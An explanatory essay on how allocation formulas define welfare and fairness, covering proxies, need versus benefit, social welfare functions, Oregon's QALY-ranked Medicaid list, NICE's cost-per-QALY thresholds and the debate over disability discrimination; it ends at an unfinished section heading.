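# Maximising welfare by formula: how allocation systems define health and fairness, and what goes wrong

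## How a welfare goal becomes a number to maximise

An allocation system is a procedure for deciding who receives something scarce. Hospitals need one for intensive-care beds, transplant services for donated organs, and welfare offices for cash, housing and caseworkers' time. Agencies have long relied on waiting lists, eligibility categories and staff judgement. Many now also use a formula or statistical model to score each person and set their place in the queue.

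A formula needs an objective function, the quantity its designers want to maximise or minimise. "Better health" cannot serve as one, because nobody can compute it or add it up across people. Someone has to replace it with something countable, such as deaths within a year, and decide how a gain to one person compares with a gain to another. Both decisions change who gets the resource, but they are easy to mistake for technical details.

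Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, boil the task down to three ingredients. There are data on a population, which link what the agency knows about each person (x) to an outcome (y). There is a utility function u, which gives the value of serving or not serving someone with that outcome. And there is a capacity α, the share of people the programme can serve. The planner then looks for the rule π that solves

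maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α,

where E stands for the average over the population and π(x) for the probability of serving a person with characteristics x.

### From goal to cutoff

Suppose a city has three hundred subsidised flats and three thousand people without a home. To turn the goal of helping them into a list of who gets a flat, the council has to do the following.

1. Name the goal. The council wants to reduce the harm that homelessness does.
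2. Choose a construct, meaning the thing the designers care about but cannot observe directly. Here it might be vulnerability.
3. Choose a target variable, also called the label: a quantity in the records that a model can learn to predict in place of the construct. The council might take a return to a shelter within two years.
4. Predict it. A statistician fits a model to past cases and computes each applicant's probability of returning.
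5. Rank the applicants by that probability.
6. Set a cutoff. The applicant in place 300 gets a flat and the applicant in place 301 does not.

The shelter record in this example is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. The number of flats determines the cutoff, which has no moral content and would be lower if there were more flats. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues want planners to treat capacity as a choice, because serving more people with a mediocre rule may do far more good than perfecting the rule for a programme that is too small. In a simplified model with normally distributed outcomes, extra capacity is worth much more than extra accuracy when the programme reaches only a small share of the population.

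American cities did something similar to the housing example. After the federal housing department told them to standardise how they assess homeless people, many adopted the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that caseworkers use to score vulnerability in a conversation of about an hour. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that evaluations indicated the score could miss part of a person's vulnerability and found worse outcomes for some groups, and that the tool's developer announced that cities should phase it out.

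Most of the problems start with the target variable, because institutions keep records for their own administration. Hospitals, for instance, collect much of their data to bill insurers. Liu and colleagues therefore see predicting costs instead of health as a natural result of what hospitals record, more than as naivety.

A proxy can fail even when it looks identical to what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how Universal Credit, the British means-tested benefit, measured monthly income over a rolling month that began when a person filed a claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. Human Rights Watch exposed the error. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found it themselves by checking whether the same claimant's income came out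 the same for different starting dates.

In hiring, an employer who wants "good" salespeople may settle for predicting sales figures, because sales are easier to monitor than charm. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this case to show how the choice of target can disadvantage a group however good the model is. The target may be more common in some groups than in others, harder to predict for some, or measured less accurately for some. The last possibility is the worst, because developers usually test a model against the same kind of records they trained it on. A model that reproduces biased arrest data will look accurate when its developers check it against more biased arrest data. Passi and Barocas also spent six months observing a corporate data science team and found that people negotiated such choices as they went along, rarely considering ethics explicitly.

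The same construct can have several plausible targets. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) found that the target for Navigate, a product that American colleges use to spot likely dropouts, varies by college: enrolment until next autumn, graduation within four years, or graduation at any time. A student who takes a year off to work and then returns misses the four-year target but may meet the last one.

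A single target has to represent every goal. An admissions officer can weigh academic promise against need or unusual experience, but a model that predicts grades leaves out need and experience unless somebody includes them in the target. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls the usual solution, a weighted mixture of several components, unwieldy and rarely the subject of serious debate. The chapter also separates two objections that critics often confuse, that a proxy matches the goal poorly and that the goal itself is wrong. If a hospital's aim is to cut spending, a model that predicts spending matches that aim well, and better data will not resolve an objection to the aim.

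### Need and benefit

Even if the council could predict returns to a shelter perfectly, it would not know whom a flat would help. Need is how badly off a person will be without the resource, and benefit is the difference the resource makes to their outcome. Y(0) is a person's outcome without the flat, say months housed over the next two years, and Y(1) is their outcome with it. Ranking by need puts people with the lowest E[Y(0) | X] first, where X is what the council knows about them, while ranking by benefit puts people with the highest E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] first.

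Need is easier to estimate than benefit because it requires only records of people who went without the resource. Estimating benefit means comparing how a person fares with a flat and without one, and nobody can observe both. A randomised trial addresses this problem by letting chance decide who is served first. Without a trial, analysts must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the caseworker's decision and the outcome. That assumption fails if, for example, a caseworker favoured applicants who seemed determined, a trait that may also affect the outcome but is not in the records. Liu and colleagues add that many deployed models predict neither need nor benefit. Developers fit these models to all past cases, whether or not the person was helped, so a group can appear to be at low risk only because the agency used to help it.

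Prediction alone is arguably enough for some decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. A ruler considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the forecast. Their medical example of the umbrella problem is joint replacement, which is painful and helps only patients who live long enough to recover. Using claims from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, they predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. In their simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

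The argument works because doctors already know roughly what a new hip does for a patient who survives. A flat, a hospital bed or a training course, by contrast, is meant to change the outcome, so ranking people by need assumes that those who are worst off also gain most.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested that assumption on five randomised trials: capital grants for very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. In most of them estimated benefit rose with need, though the estimates were very uncertain, and in the job-training trial it did not vary with need. Ranking people by need tended to do a little better than picking them at random. Ranking by estimated benefit clearly beat ranking by need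 only in the Tennessee trial, because most of the trials had too little data to predict who would gain.

Sharma and Wilder then let the benefit ranking use people's actual outcomes, and it beat ranking by need in all five trials. It still did better when they gave a person at the 75th percentile of need twice the weight of a person at the 25th, and ranking by need usually did better only when that ratio was about 4.5 or more. No agency could know these outcomes in advance, so this second experiment shows the most that ranking by benefit could achieve. For an agency with ordinary records, need remains a defensible stand-in for benefit, though a weaker one than its popularity suggests.

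Targeting the people with the worst predicted outcomes can also backfire. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to renew financial aid in an experiment with over 53,000 American college students. In one year, reminding everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37 percent. Targeting the students least likely to file was detrimental. The reminders most helped students with a middling likelihood of filing, and the preferred policy achieved about 75 percent of the total effect by contacting half of the students.

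Some planners will want to serve the neediest anyway, because they believe the neediest have the strongest claim. That is a moral position, and Liu and colleagues ask only that agencies state it openly. A mathematical model can also hide the choice between need and benefit. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) assumes that aid raises everyone's welfare by the same fixed amount, up to a ceiling. Under that assumption, nobody gains more than the worst off, so ranking people by need gives the same order as ranking them by benefit.

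### Adding up welfare across people

Once each person's welfare has a number, the planner needs a way to compare whole allocations. A social welfare function combines the individual numbers, u₁ to uₙ, into one score W for the group. The simplest is utilitarian aggregation, which adds up the benefits and ranks allocations by their total. People accept the sum because it counts everyone equally, but resist it because it ignores who gains and who loses.

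The main formulas are these:

- Sum: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Weighted sum: W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. Each w is a welfare weight, a multiplier that makes a benefit to one person count for more or less than the same benefit to another.
- Priority to the worse off: W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ), where f is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly. With a square root, a step from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more than twice as much as a step from 0.8 to 0.9.
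- Maximin: W = the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ. Only the worst-off person counts. The rule goes back to the philosopher John Rawls.
- Nash product: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Doubling one person's welfare is worth as much as doubling anyone else's.

Weights can follow health or something else entirely. Sharma and Wilder tied theirs to predicted need, while *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) scores medical allocations with extra weight on survival gains for socially disadvantaged patients. Every formula on the list assumes that one person's welfare is comparable with another's, which is easier to accept for survival chances than for happiness. (Statistical fairness measures, which compare a model's errors between groups, are a separate subject.)

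Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, use a formula that joins several of these rules together, the weighted power mean:

W = (w₁u₁^q + w₂u₂^q + … + wₙuₙ^q)^(1/q), with weights that add up to 1.

At q = 1 the welfare function is the weighted sum. At q = 0 it is defined as the Nash product, with the weights as exponents, and at q = −∞ it is maximin. Lowering q from 1 gives increasing priority to the people who are worst off. Two other families of welfare functions are named after Gini and Kolm. In the Gini family, the weights depend on rank, and the worst-off person gets the largest weight. In the Kolm family, giving everybody the same extra amount raises the score by exactly that amount.

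### One bed, three patients

An invented case shows how much hangs on these choices. A hospital has one intensive-care bed and three patients.

| Patient | Survival chance without the bed | Survival chance with it | Years to live if the patient survives | Gain in survival chance | Gain in expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
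| C | 0.05 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

A doctor who wants to save the most lives gives the bed to B. One who wants to save the most years of life gives it to A. One who wants to help the patient least likely to survive without the bed gives it to C. All three doctors agree on every medical fact and have done the arithmetic correctly.

The doctors differ in what they count as well as in how they add it up, and the two choices interact:

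| Rule | Welfare counted as survival chance | Welfare counted as expected life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | A |
| Sum of square roots | B | C |
| Nash product | B and C tie | B and C tie |
| Maximin | C | B |

Maximin changes its answer because who is "worst off" depends on the measure. C has the lowest chance of survival, but B has slightly fewer expected years (1.2 against 1.25). The Nash product compares only proportional gains. The bed multiplies A's chance by one and a half and those of B and C by six each, so counting years does not change the comparison. Under the power mean with equal weights, applied to survival chances, B wins for every q between 0 and 1 and C wins for every q below 0. Changing q can therefore move the bed from one to the other without changing any medical estimate. Quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year by a score for its quality, would add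 another column to the table.

The hospital could also draw lots, which treats all three patients alike in that each has a one-in-three chance of the bed. The expected number of lives saved would be 0.35, compared with 0.5 if B got the bed.

### Rules that change with the crisis

Hospitals use more than one rule. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from the observation that doctors usually treat the sickest first but switch in a disaster to those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines made saving the most lives the primary goal. Italian guidance from the first months of Covid-19 included life expectancy as well as the probability of survival. Of the three patients above, the New York wording favours B and the Italian wording favours A, although both documents are utilitarian.

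Such a switch is awkward to write into a formula, because the decision it leads to can contradict the reason for making it. Suppose a hospital has two patients, with survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and one ventilator that doubles the chance of whoever gets it. If the stronger patient gets it, the average chance is 0.55 and the lowest is 0.1. If the weaker patient gets it, the average is 0.35 and the lowest is 0.2. The hospital measures welfare by the average chance in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and by the lowest chance otherwise. If the doctors assume a crisis, they treat the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, so there was no crisis. If they assume no crisis, they treat the weaker patient and welfare is 0.2, so there was one.

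Echenique and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one. In their ventilator model the welfare level v has to satisfy

v = (1 − ρ(v)) × average + ρ(v) × minimum,

where ρ is the weight on the worst-off patient and rises from 0 to 1 as v rises. Since v appears on both sides, the planner has to find the value at which they agree. In the simplest case, ρ(v) = v, the answer is v = average / (1 + average − minimum). That gives about 0.38 for treating the stronger patient and 0.30 for treating the weaker, so the stronger one gets the ventilator.

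With many patients of these two kinds, the best policy in the model depends on what share of them are weak. If there are ventilators for half of all patients, treating the weakest first is best as long as they make up less than about 19 percent of the total. If there are ventilators for only a fifth, the limit falls to 15 percent. Once the weak patients outnumber the ventilators, treating the strong first is always best. The shifting weight matters less to this last result than it seems to. When there are too few ventilators for all the weak patients, the minimum stays at 0.1 however many of them doctors save, so the choice depends on the average. Any fixed mixture of average and minimum would give the same answer.

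The paper also develops the reverse rule, under which concern for the worst off grows as welfare falls. It suggests this rule for early vaccination campaigns, when immunity is low and the most vulnerable come first. The mathematics allows either rule, so a hospital or health ministry still has to argue for one.

Pardeshi and colleagues address a different problem, in which agencies allocate repeatedly and learn about benefits only from the results. One of their examples is a care programme that divides community health workers' visits among patients with chronic illnesses. In each round the programme sets the probability pᵢ that person i gets a visit. The average benefit of a visit to that person, μᵢ, is unknown. The chosen welfare function applies to the products μᵢpᵢ. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of every μᵢ, picks the probabilities that would be best if the estimates were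 true, and corrects the estimates as results come in. The planner can use any welfare function that is concave, never falls when somebody gains, and does not change too steeply. The cumulative loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

These welfare functions use chances rather than results because, after any single round, the people who got nothing have a benefit of zero, which makes both the Nash product and the minimum zero no matter who was lucky. Using chances also lets a welfare function recommend a lottery. For the three patients, applying maximin to their survival chances before the draw leads to a weighted lottery that gives C the bed with a probability of 73 percent and B with 27 percent. This raises both patients' survival chances to about 0.23, whereas giving the bed to C outright would leave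 B at 0.1.

The model of Pardeshi and colleagues would give different odds, because it sets the welfare of anyone who gets nothing at zero. A's 0.6 chance of surviving without help therefore drops out of the calculation, which uses only the gains of 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. Maximin now equalises expected gains, giving C a 43 percent chance of the bed, A 36 percent and B 21 percent. A, who is safest without the bed, gets better odds than B, who will probably die without it. The Nash product with equal weights gives each patient a one-third chance, as in the plain lottery.

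## Ranking treatments by quality-adjusted life years in Oregon and England

Public insurers have to choose which treatments to pay for. Oregon and England have both tried to make that choice by formula. They measured the benefit of each treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), added it up across patients and compared the total with the cost.

### Building a QALY

The health economist Alan Williams, who helped develop the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), counted a year of healthy life as 1, a year of unhealthy life as less than 1 and being dead as 0. Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, quotes his definition before attacking it.

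The score for an unhealthy year comes from a questionnaire and a survey. The questionnaire describes health along a few attributes, each with a few levels. Five attributes with three levels each, for instance, give 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. England uses one called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and discomfort, and anxiety and depression. The survey then asks people, usually members of the public, how bad such states are. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes several ways of asking, including these:

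- Rating scale: the respondent places the state between 0 (death) and 100 (perfect health). A mark at 70 gives a score of 0.7.
- Time trade-off: the respondent decides how much life to give up for better health. Someone who finds ten years in the state as good as seven healthy years gives it 0.7.
- Standard gamble: the respondent chooses between the state for certain and a gamble on full health or death. Someone who takes the gamble only if the chance of full health is at least 70 percent gives it 0.7.

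Real respondents seldom agree so neatly, and the same state can get different scores depending on the method and the wording.

The last step is to multiply quality of life by years lived. Suppose a patient would live four years at a quality of 0.5 with standard care, and six years at 0.8 with a new drug. The patient would have 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs without the drug and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 with it, a gain of 2.8. If the drug adds £56,000 to the cost of care, it costs £20,000 per QALY. Of the 2.8 QALYs gained, 1.2 come from better health in the four years the patient would have lived anyway. The other 1.6 come from the two extra years, and the dispute over disability is mostly about this part of the gain.

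Ranking treatments by cost per QALY follows from maximising the utilitarian sum. If an insurer pays for one treatment at $50,000 per QALY and refuses another at $10,000, moving $50,000 from the first to the second loses one QALY and gains five. Such transfers can raise the total until every funded treatment costs less per QALY than every unfunded one. The insurer should therefore fund treatments in order of cost per QALY, starting with the lowest, until the money runs out. The cost per QALY at that point is its threshold.

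### Oregon's formula

In 1989 the Oregon legislature set out to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line. When money was short, the state would drop treatments instead of people. An eleven-member Health Services Commission had to rank the treatments. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the commissioners found no precedent anywhere in the world and started from scratch.

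The commission split medicine into pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and appendectomy. In May 1990 it ranked them by

C / (NB × D),

where C is the cost of treatment, NB the net benefit (the average improvement in the quality score) and D the number of years the benefit lasts. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces the congressional evaluation, which works through surgery for chronic ear infection. Clinicians estimated how patients would fare:

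| Outcome | Quality score | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Limited recreation and trouble learning or thinking | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The average score is 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, so the net benefit is 0.241. The commission assumed that the benefit would last 69 years, until age 75. Surgery cost $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

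The result depends heavily on the first row. Preventing deaths accounts for 0.14 of the 0.241, because the clinicians estimated a 15 percent risk of death without surgery, which is startlingly high for an ear infection. If surgery made no difference to deaths and those patients stayed healthy, the cost per QALY would be about $215.

The quality scores came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who rated six limitations on daily life and 23 symptoms. The commission subtracted the average loss for each from a perfect score of 1. Congress's analysts compared the results with those of an earlier in-person survey in San Diego.

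| Problem | Taken off the score in Oregon | Taken off in San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |
| Bad burns over large areas of the body | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.290 |

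More than half of the comparable scores were within 20 percent of each other. The large gaps in the first three rows probably come from the order of the questions. Interviewers in Oregon asked about the wheelchair by itself, but they mentioned loss of consciousness only as an addition to being in a nursing home, confined to bed and unable to eat without help. Losing consciousness seemed to add little to that, so seizures and comas received a smaller deduction than being overweight or having acne (0.215). Thirty-eight percent of respondents also gave some contradictory answers.

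Such differences can change the value of saving a life. If a patient survives but needs a wheelchair, each year of survival is worth 0.63 QALYs with the Oregon figure and 0.94 with the San Diego one.

### Tooth caps and appendicitis

The list the formula produced failed immediately. The commissioners, both doctors and laypeople, rejected it and never sent it to the legislature. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports that the list ranked dental caps for exposed pulp at about the same level as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal. DiPrete and Coffman recall that treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

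Nothing has to go wrong in the arithmetic for this to happen. With invented numbers:

| | Tooth cap | Emergency surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 | $4,800 |
| Net benefit | 0.1 | 1 |
| Years it lasts | 4 | 48 |
| QALYs | 0.4 | 48 |
| Cost per QALY | $100 | $100 |

For the price of one operation, the state can cap 120 teeth. At 0.4 QALYs per cap, this also produces 48 QALYs, so the formula ranks the two treatments equally. If the dentist charges $39 per cap, capping ranks higher. A utilitarian sum gives no weight to the fact that one person dies without the operation, while 120 people have toothache without the caps.

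The physician David Hadorn argued that better data would not have fixed the list. People want to save those whose lives are in danger first, even when the money would produce more health elsewhere, a preference ethicists call the rule of rescue. On this view, the commissioners had found a fault in the objective function itself.

Baron and Ubel suspected that psychology was partly to blame. Their first suggestion was that people exaggerate small problems on rating scales. In one earlier survey, respondents imagined a bump on the hand that ached about once a month but was otherwise painless, and gave it an average of 92 out of 100. Taken literally, this means that curing twelve or thirteen such bumps would be worth as much as preventing one death. People answer differently when asked to compare numbers of patients. Someone who rates a condition at 50, halfway between death and health, may still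 prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it, which implies a score of at least 75.

The other suggestion was that people who look at a finished ranking concentrate on the benefit to each patient and neglect costs. Baron and Ubel showed 70 internet users the costs of 16 treatments, asked them to rate the treatments, and then showed them the resulting ranking. Twenty-three left it unchanged. The others tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up, but the tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and its movement. An effect that small can explain some changes to a list, but hardly its unanimous rejection. Exaggerated scores for minor complaints are a more serious problem, because they would make a list wrong even by utilitarian standards.

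### Moving treatments by hand

In its second attempt, the commission sorted the pairs into 17 categories, ranked the categories, and then ranked the pairs within each category by net benefit. Treatments that bring full recovery from fatal acute conditions ranked highest, followed by maternity care. Treatments that bring little or no improvement, such as those for viral warts, ranked lowest. The commission also removed cost from the formula, so an appendectomy now ranked above wart removal regardless of how many warts a doctor could remove for the same price.

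The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved whatever looked wrong. Their staff thought this affected about a quarter of the pairs. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that more than half had moved by at least 25 lines and almost a quarter by at least 100. Acne rose from line 596 to 392. Drug treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure that many doctors regarded as untreatable, fell from 166 to 606. The final list of 1991 had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. The moves by hand caused 30 pairs to gain coverage and 30 to lose it. The Office concluded that the estimates of net benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final order.

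Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, and the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it on 3 August 1992. His department had found considerable evidence that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, which would conflict with the new Americans with Disabilities Act. The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, arguing that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. Oregon's own commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than people who had not.

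Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had made only a limited difference, but the state's own analysis gave this little support. Replacing every survey value with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161. The department also objected to the commissioners' use of "quality of life" and "ability to function" as reasons for moving treatments by hand. It saw no medical reason to cover liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis (line 366) but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol (line 690).

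The commission removed the survey data, which had been banned as a source of bias, and the programme went ahead. DiPrete and Coffman remember being told that only two factors were acceptable, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, although the refusal had mentioned a wide range. With fewer measurements, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement, which made it harder to see where the values behind the ranking came from. By DiPrete and Coffman's account, many of the public's values came back through that judgement.

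Oregon still ranks treatments by formula, but the formula is very different. The version that the commission completed in 2006 multiplies a weight for the category by a sum of points, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for medical care. The points cover lost healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of the patients and, in some categories, the prevention of complications. Cost is used only to break ties. In an example from the State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology*, schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600 and a mild sprain 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. In 2007 the covered part of the list still cost about 90 percent as much as the whole list would have, because much expensive care ranks high.

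### England's threshold

England has kept cost per QALY central to its decisions about new medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which ones the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It works out how much more a medicine costs than current care, divides that by the extra QALYs it brings, and compares the result with a threshold. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that, until 2026, a medicine below £20,000 per QALY would normally pass. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 the medicine did not count as cost-effective.

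NICE's cost-effectiveness range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year. According to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, the rise was confirmed on 1 December 2025 and took effect on 1 April 2026. It was the first in 20 years. NICE already recommended 91 percent of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expects to recommend three to five more a year under the new range.

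Raising the threshold may harm patients the committees never see. If the NHS budget is fixed, money for a new medicine comes out of other care. Suppose that care produces a QALY for every £15,000. If the NHS then buys a medicine at £30,000 per QALY, two QALYs are lost for each one gained. To maximise total QALYs, a health service should set its threshold at the cost per QALY of the care it gives up. Neither the old range nor the rise was based on measurements of that cost. The government announced the rise as part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States, according to *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), published by the ABPI, the British drug industry's association. NICE says the aim is to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy, which may be a good reason to pay more for medicines but is not a gain in health.

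Ministers also needed a new legal power to impose the change. NICE defended this, arguing that the elected government should decide how much to spend overall in a tax-funded service.

NICE departs from the plain sum in other ways. It can pay more where a disease involves serious health inequalities, as with gene editing for sickle cell disease, and for ultra-rare diseases NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000. Its severity modifier, introduced in 2022, is an explicit welfare weight. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of healthy people of the same age and sex, and multiplies the gains from a new treatment as follows:

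| Share of expected QALYs lost to the condition | Number of QALYs lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 85 percent | Fewer than 12 | 1 |
| 85 to 95 percent | 12 to 18 | 1.2 |
| At least 95 percent | At least 18 | 1.7 |

The measure that gives the higher weight applies. If people of a certain age normally have 15 QALYs ahead of them and patients with a disease have one, the patients have lost 14 QALYs, or 93 percent, and the weight is 1.2. Older patients can reach the top weight only through the percentage lost, because they have fewer than 18 QALYs to lose.

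A weight of 1.7 has the same effect as raising the new threshold to between £42,500 and £59,500. This weighting is much milder than Oregon's categories, because enough small benefits together can still outweigh saving a life.

### Does disability count twice?

John Harris, a British philosopher, had attacked the approach before Oregon tried it. He accepted QALYs as a way of choosing between two treatments for one patient, who may well prefer a short healthy life to a long miserable one. But he argued that someone who would make that choice for himself need not agree to die so that a healthier stranger can live.

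In one of Harris's examples, six people can each gain a year of life and a seventh, George, can gain seven years, but George's operation costs five times as much. With a budget for six ordinary operations, treating George and one other person produces the most QALYs, eight instead of six, but five people lose a year they could have had. Harris would treat the six, because he counts each life equally, regardless of how many years treatment would add.

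Harris's best-known objection is that ranking by QALYs puts disabled people in double jeopardy. They have already suffered the misfortune of disability, and because it lowers their quality score, they then rank behind others for treatment that would save their lives. Harris imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia and another patient who would have about five years of perfect health. At Oregon's score of 0.63 for using a wheelchair, eight years of survival with paraplegia outweigh five healthy years, which weakens the example. But the objection holds whenever both patients would live equally long.

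The new drug from the earlier example shows where the effect comes from. Suppose some patients also have a lifelong disability that lowers their score by 0.3. The drug takes them from 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 QALYs to 6 × 0.5 = 3, a gain of 2.2 instead of 2.8, so the cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to about £25,500. The improvement in their first four years is still worth 1.2 QALYs, but the two extra years are worth 1.0 instead of 1.6.

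An agency that evaluates a medicine for everyone with a disease does not normally compare patients in this way. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* therefore treats the problem as more philosophical than practical. The problem becomes practical when the disease itself is disabling, because a drug that prolongs life without removing the disability receives a lower score for each year it adds.

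Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, concede that the effect exists but deny that it is unjust. Pomona College's philosophy course notes, *QALYs and the original position*, describe the exchange. Singer and colleagues point out that people in poor health often benefit from QALYs, because a treatment that improves quality of life can do more for someone whose quality of life is low to begin with. For life-saving treatment, they use John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. They argue that self-interested people in that position would want to save the life that is most worth having to the person who lives it.

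The course notes give a numerical example in which Otto and Richard both need a heart and only one is available. With it, Otto would live 20 years in full health and Richard 38. Somebody with an even chance of being either man can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if Richard gets the heart, but only 14.5 if a coin toss decides. The calculation is the notes' own, and it assumes that people want the highest average. A more cautious person might prefer the coin toss, which gives Otto ten expected years instead of none but lowers the average by 4.5 years.

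Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, and that people behind the veil have no way to prefer one survivor to another. He also distrusted the method because people behind a veil could agree to something unjust, such as slavery. *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance* (1996) defended the QALY rule, arguing that a rational egoist could consistently choose it.

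The veil argument has a separate weakness. People behind the veil would care what life with a disability is like for those who live it, but surveys of the public record what other people imagine. If wheelchair users would take off 0.06 and the public takes off 0.37, a self-interested chooser has no reason to use the public's figure. But switching to patients' own scores would reduce the value of a treatment that lets someone walk again from 0.37 to 0.06 a year.

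Some critics would instead give all added years of life the same value, whatever the person's health, and use quality scores only for the years that a patient would have lived anyway. The drug would then produce 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 QALYs per patient, with or without the disability, at a cost of £17,500 per QALY.

But a drug that adds two good years and one that adds two years of severe pain would also score the same. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord argue in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that every attempt to remove one such problem creates another elsewhere. Suppose that saving a disabled person is exactly as good as saving a healthy one. Saving the disabled person and curing the disability has the same result as saving a healthy person, so it is no better than saving the disabled person without the cure, and the cure is worth nothing. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*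 proposes a weaker requirement, that longer survival be worth as much or more for people in worse health.

The case against ordinary QALYs is strongest for the lowest-rated health states. Survey respondents rate some states as worse than death, which gives them values below zero. *The QALY is ableist* points out that prolonging the life of someone in such a state produces negative QALYs. Ten more years at −0.1 come to −1 QALY, so a treatment that provided them would count as harmful even if it were free and the patient wanted it.

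### Limits in American law

American law has moved towards Harris's position on survival. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the health secretary from using cost per QALY as a threshold for what Medicare covers, in a passage quoted by the asthma and allergy patients' organisation AAFA (2023). It also bars a federally created research institute from using one to recommend care. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 forbids Medicare's administrators from giving less value to extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people when they evaluate medicines. Both laws are aimed at federal bodies, but in Oregon a House committee voted in early 2024 for a bill to remove QALYs from the state's list, as Terdal records.

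*Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule from the federal health department (HHS), set a broader limit when it took effect on 8 July 2024. It covers any organisation that receives the department's money, including state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals. These organisations may not use a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone care or give them an unequal chance of it. The wording was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) in May 2025.

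The rule does not ban QALYs outright. Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act* notes that organisations may keep using value assessments that do not discriminate. A Medicaid programme could presumably still use quality scores to compare two painkillers, since neither extends life. If it compared two cancer drugs, it would have to count an extra year of life for a patient in a wheelchair as much as an extra year for any other patient.

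## Predicting health care costs to find the sickest patients in the United States

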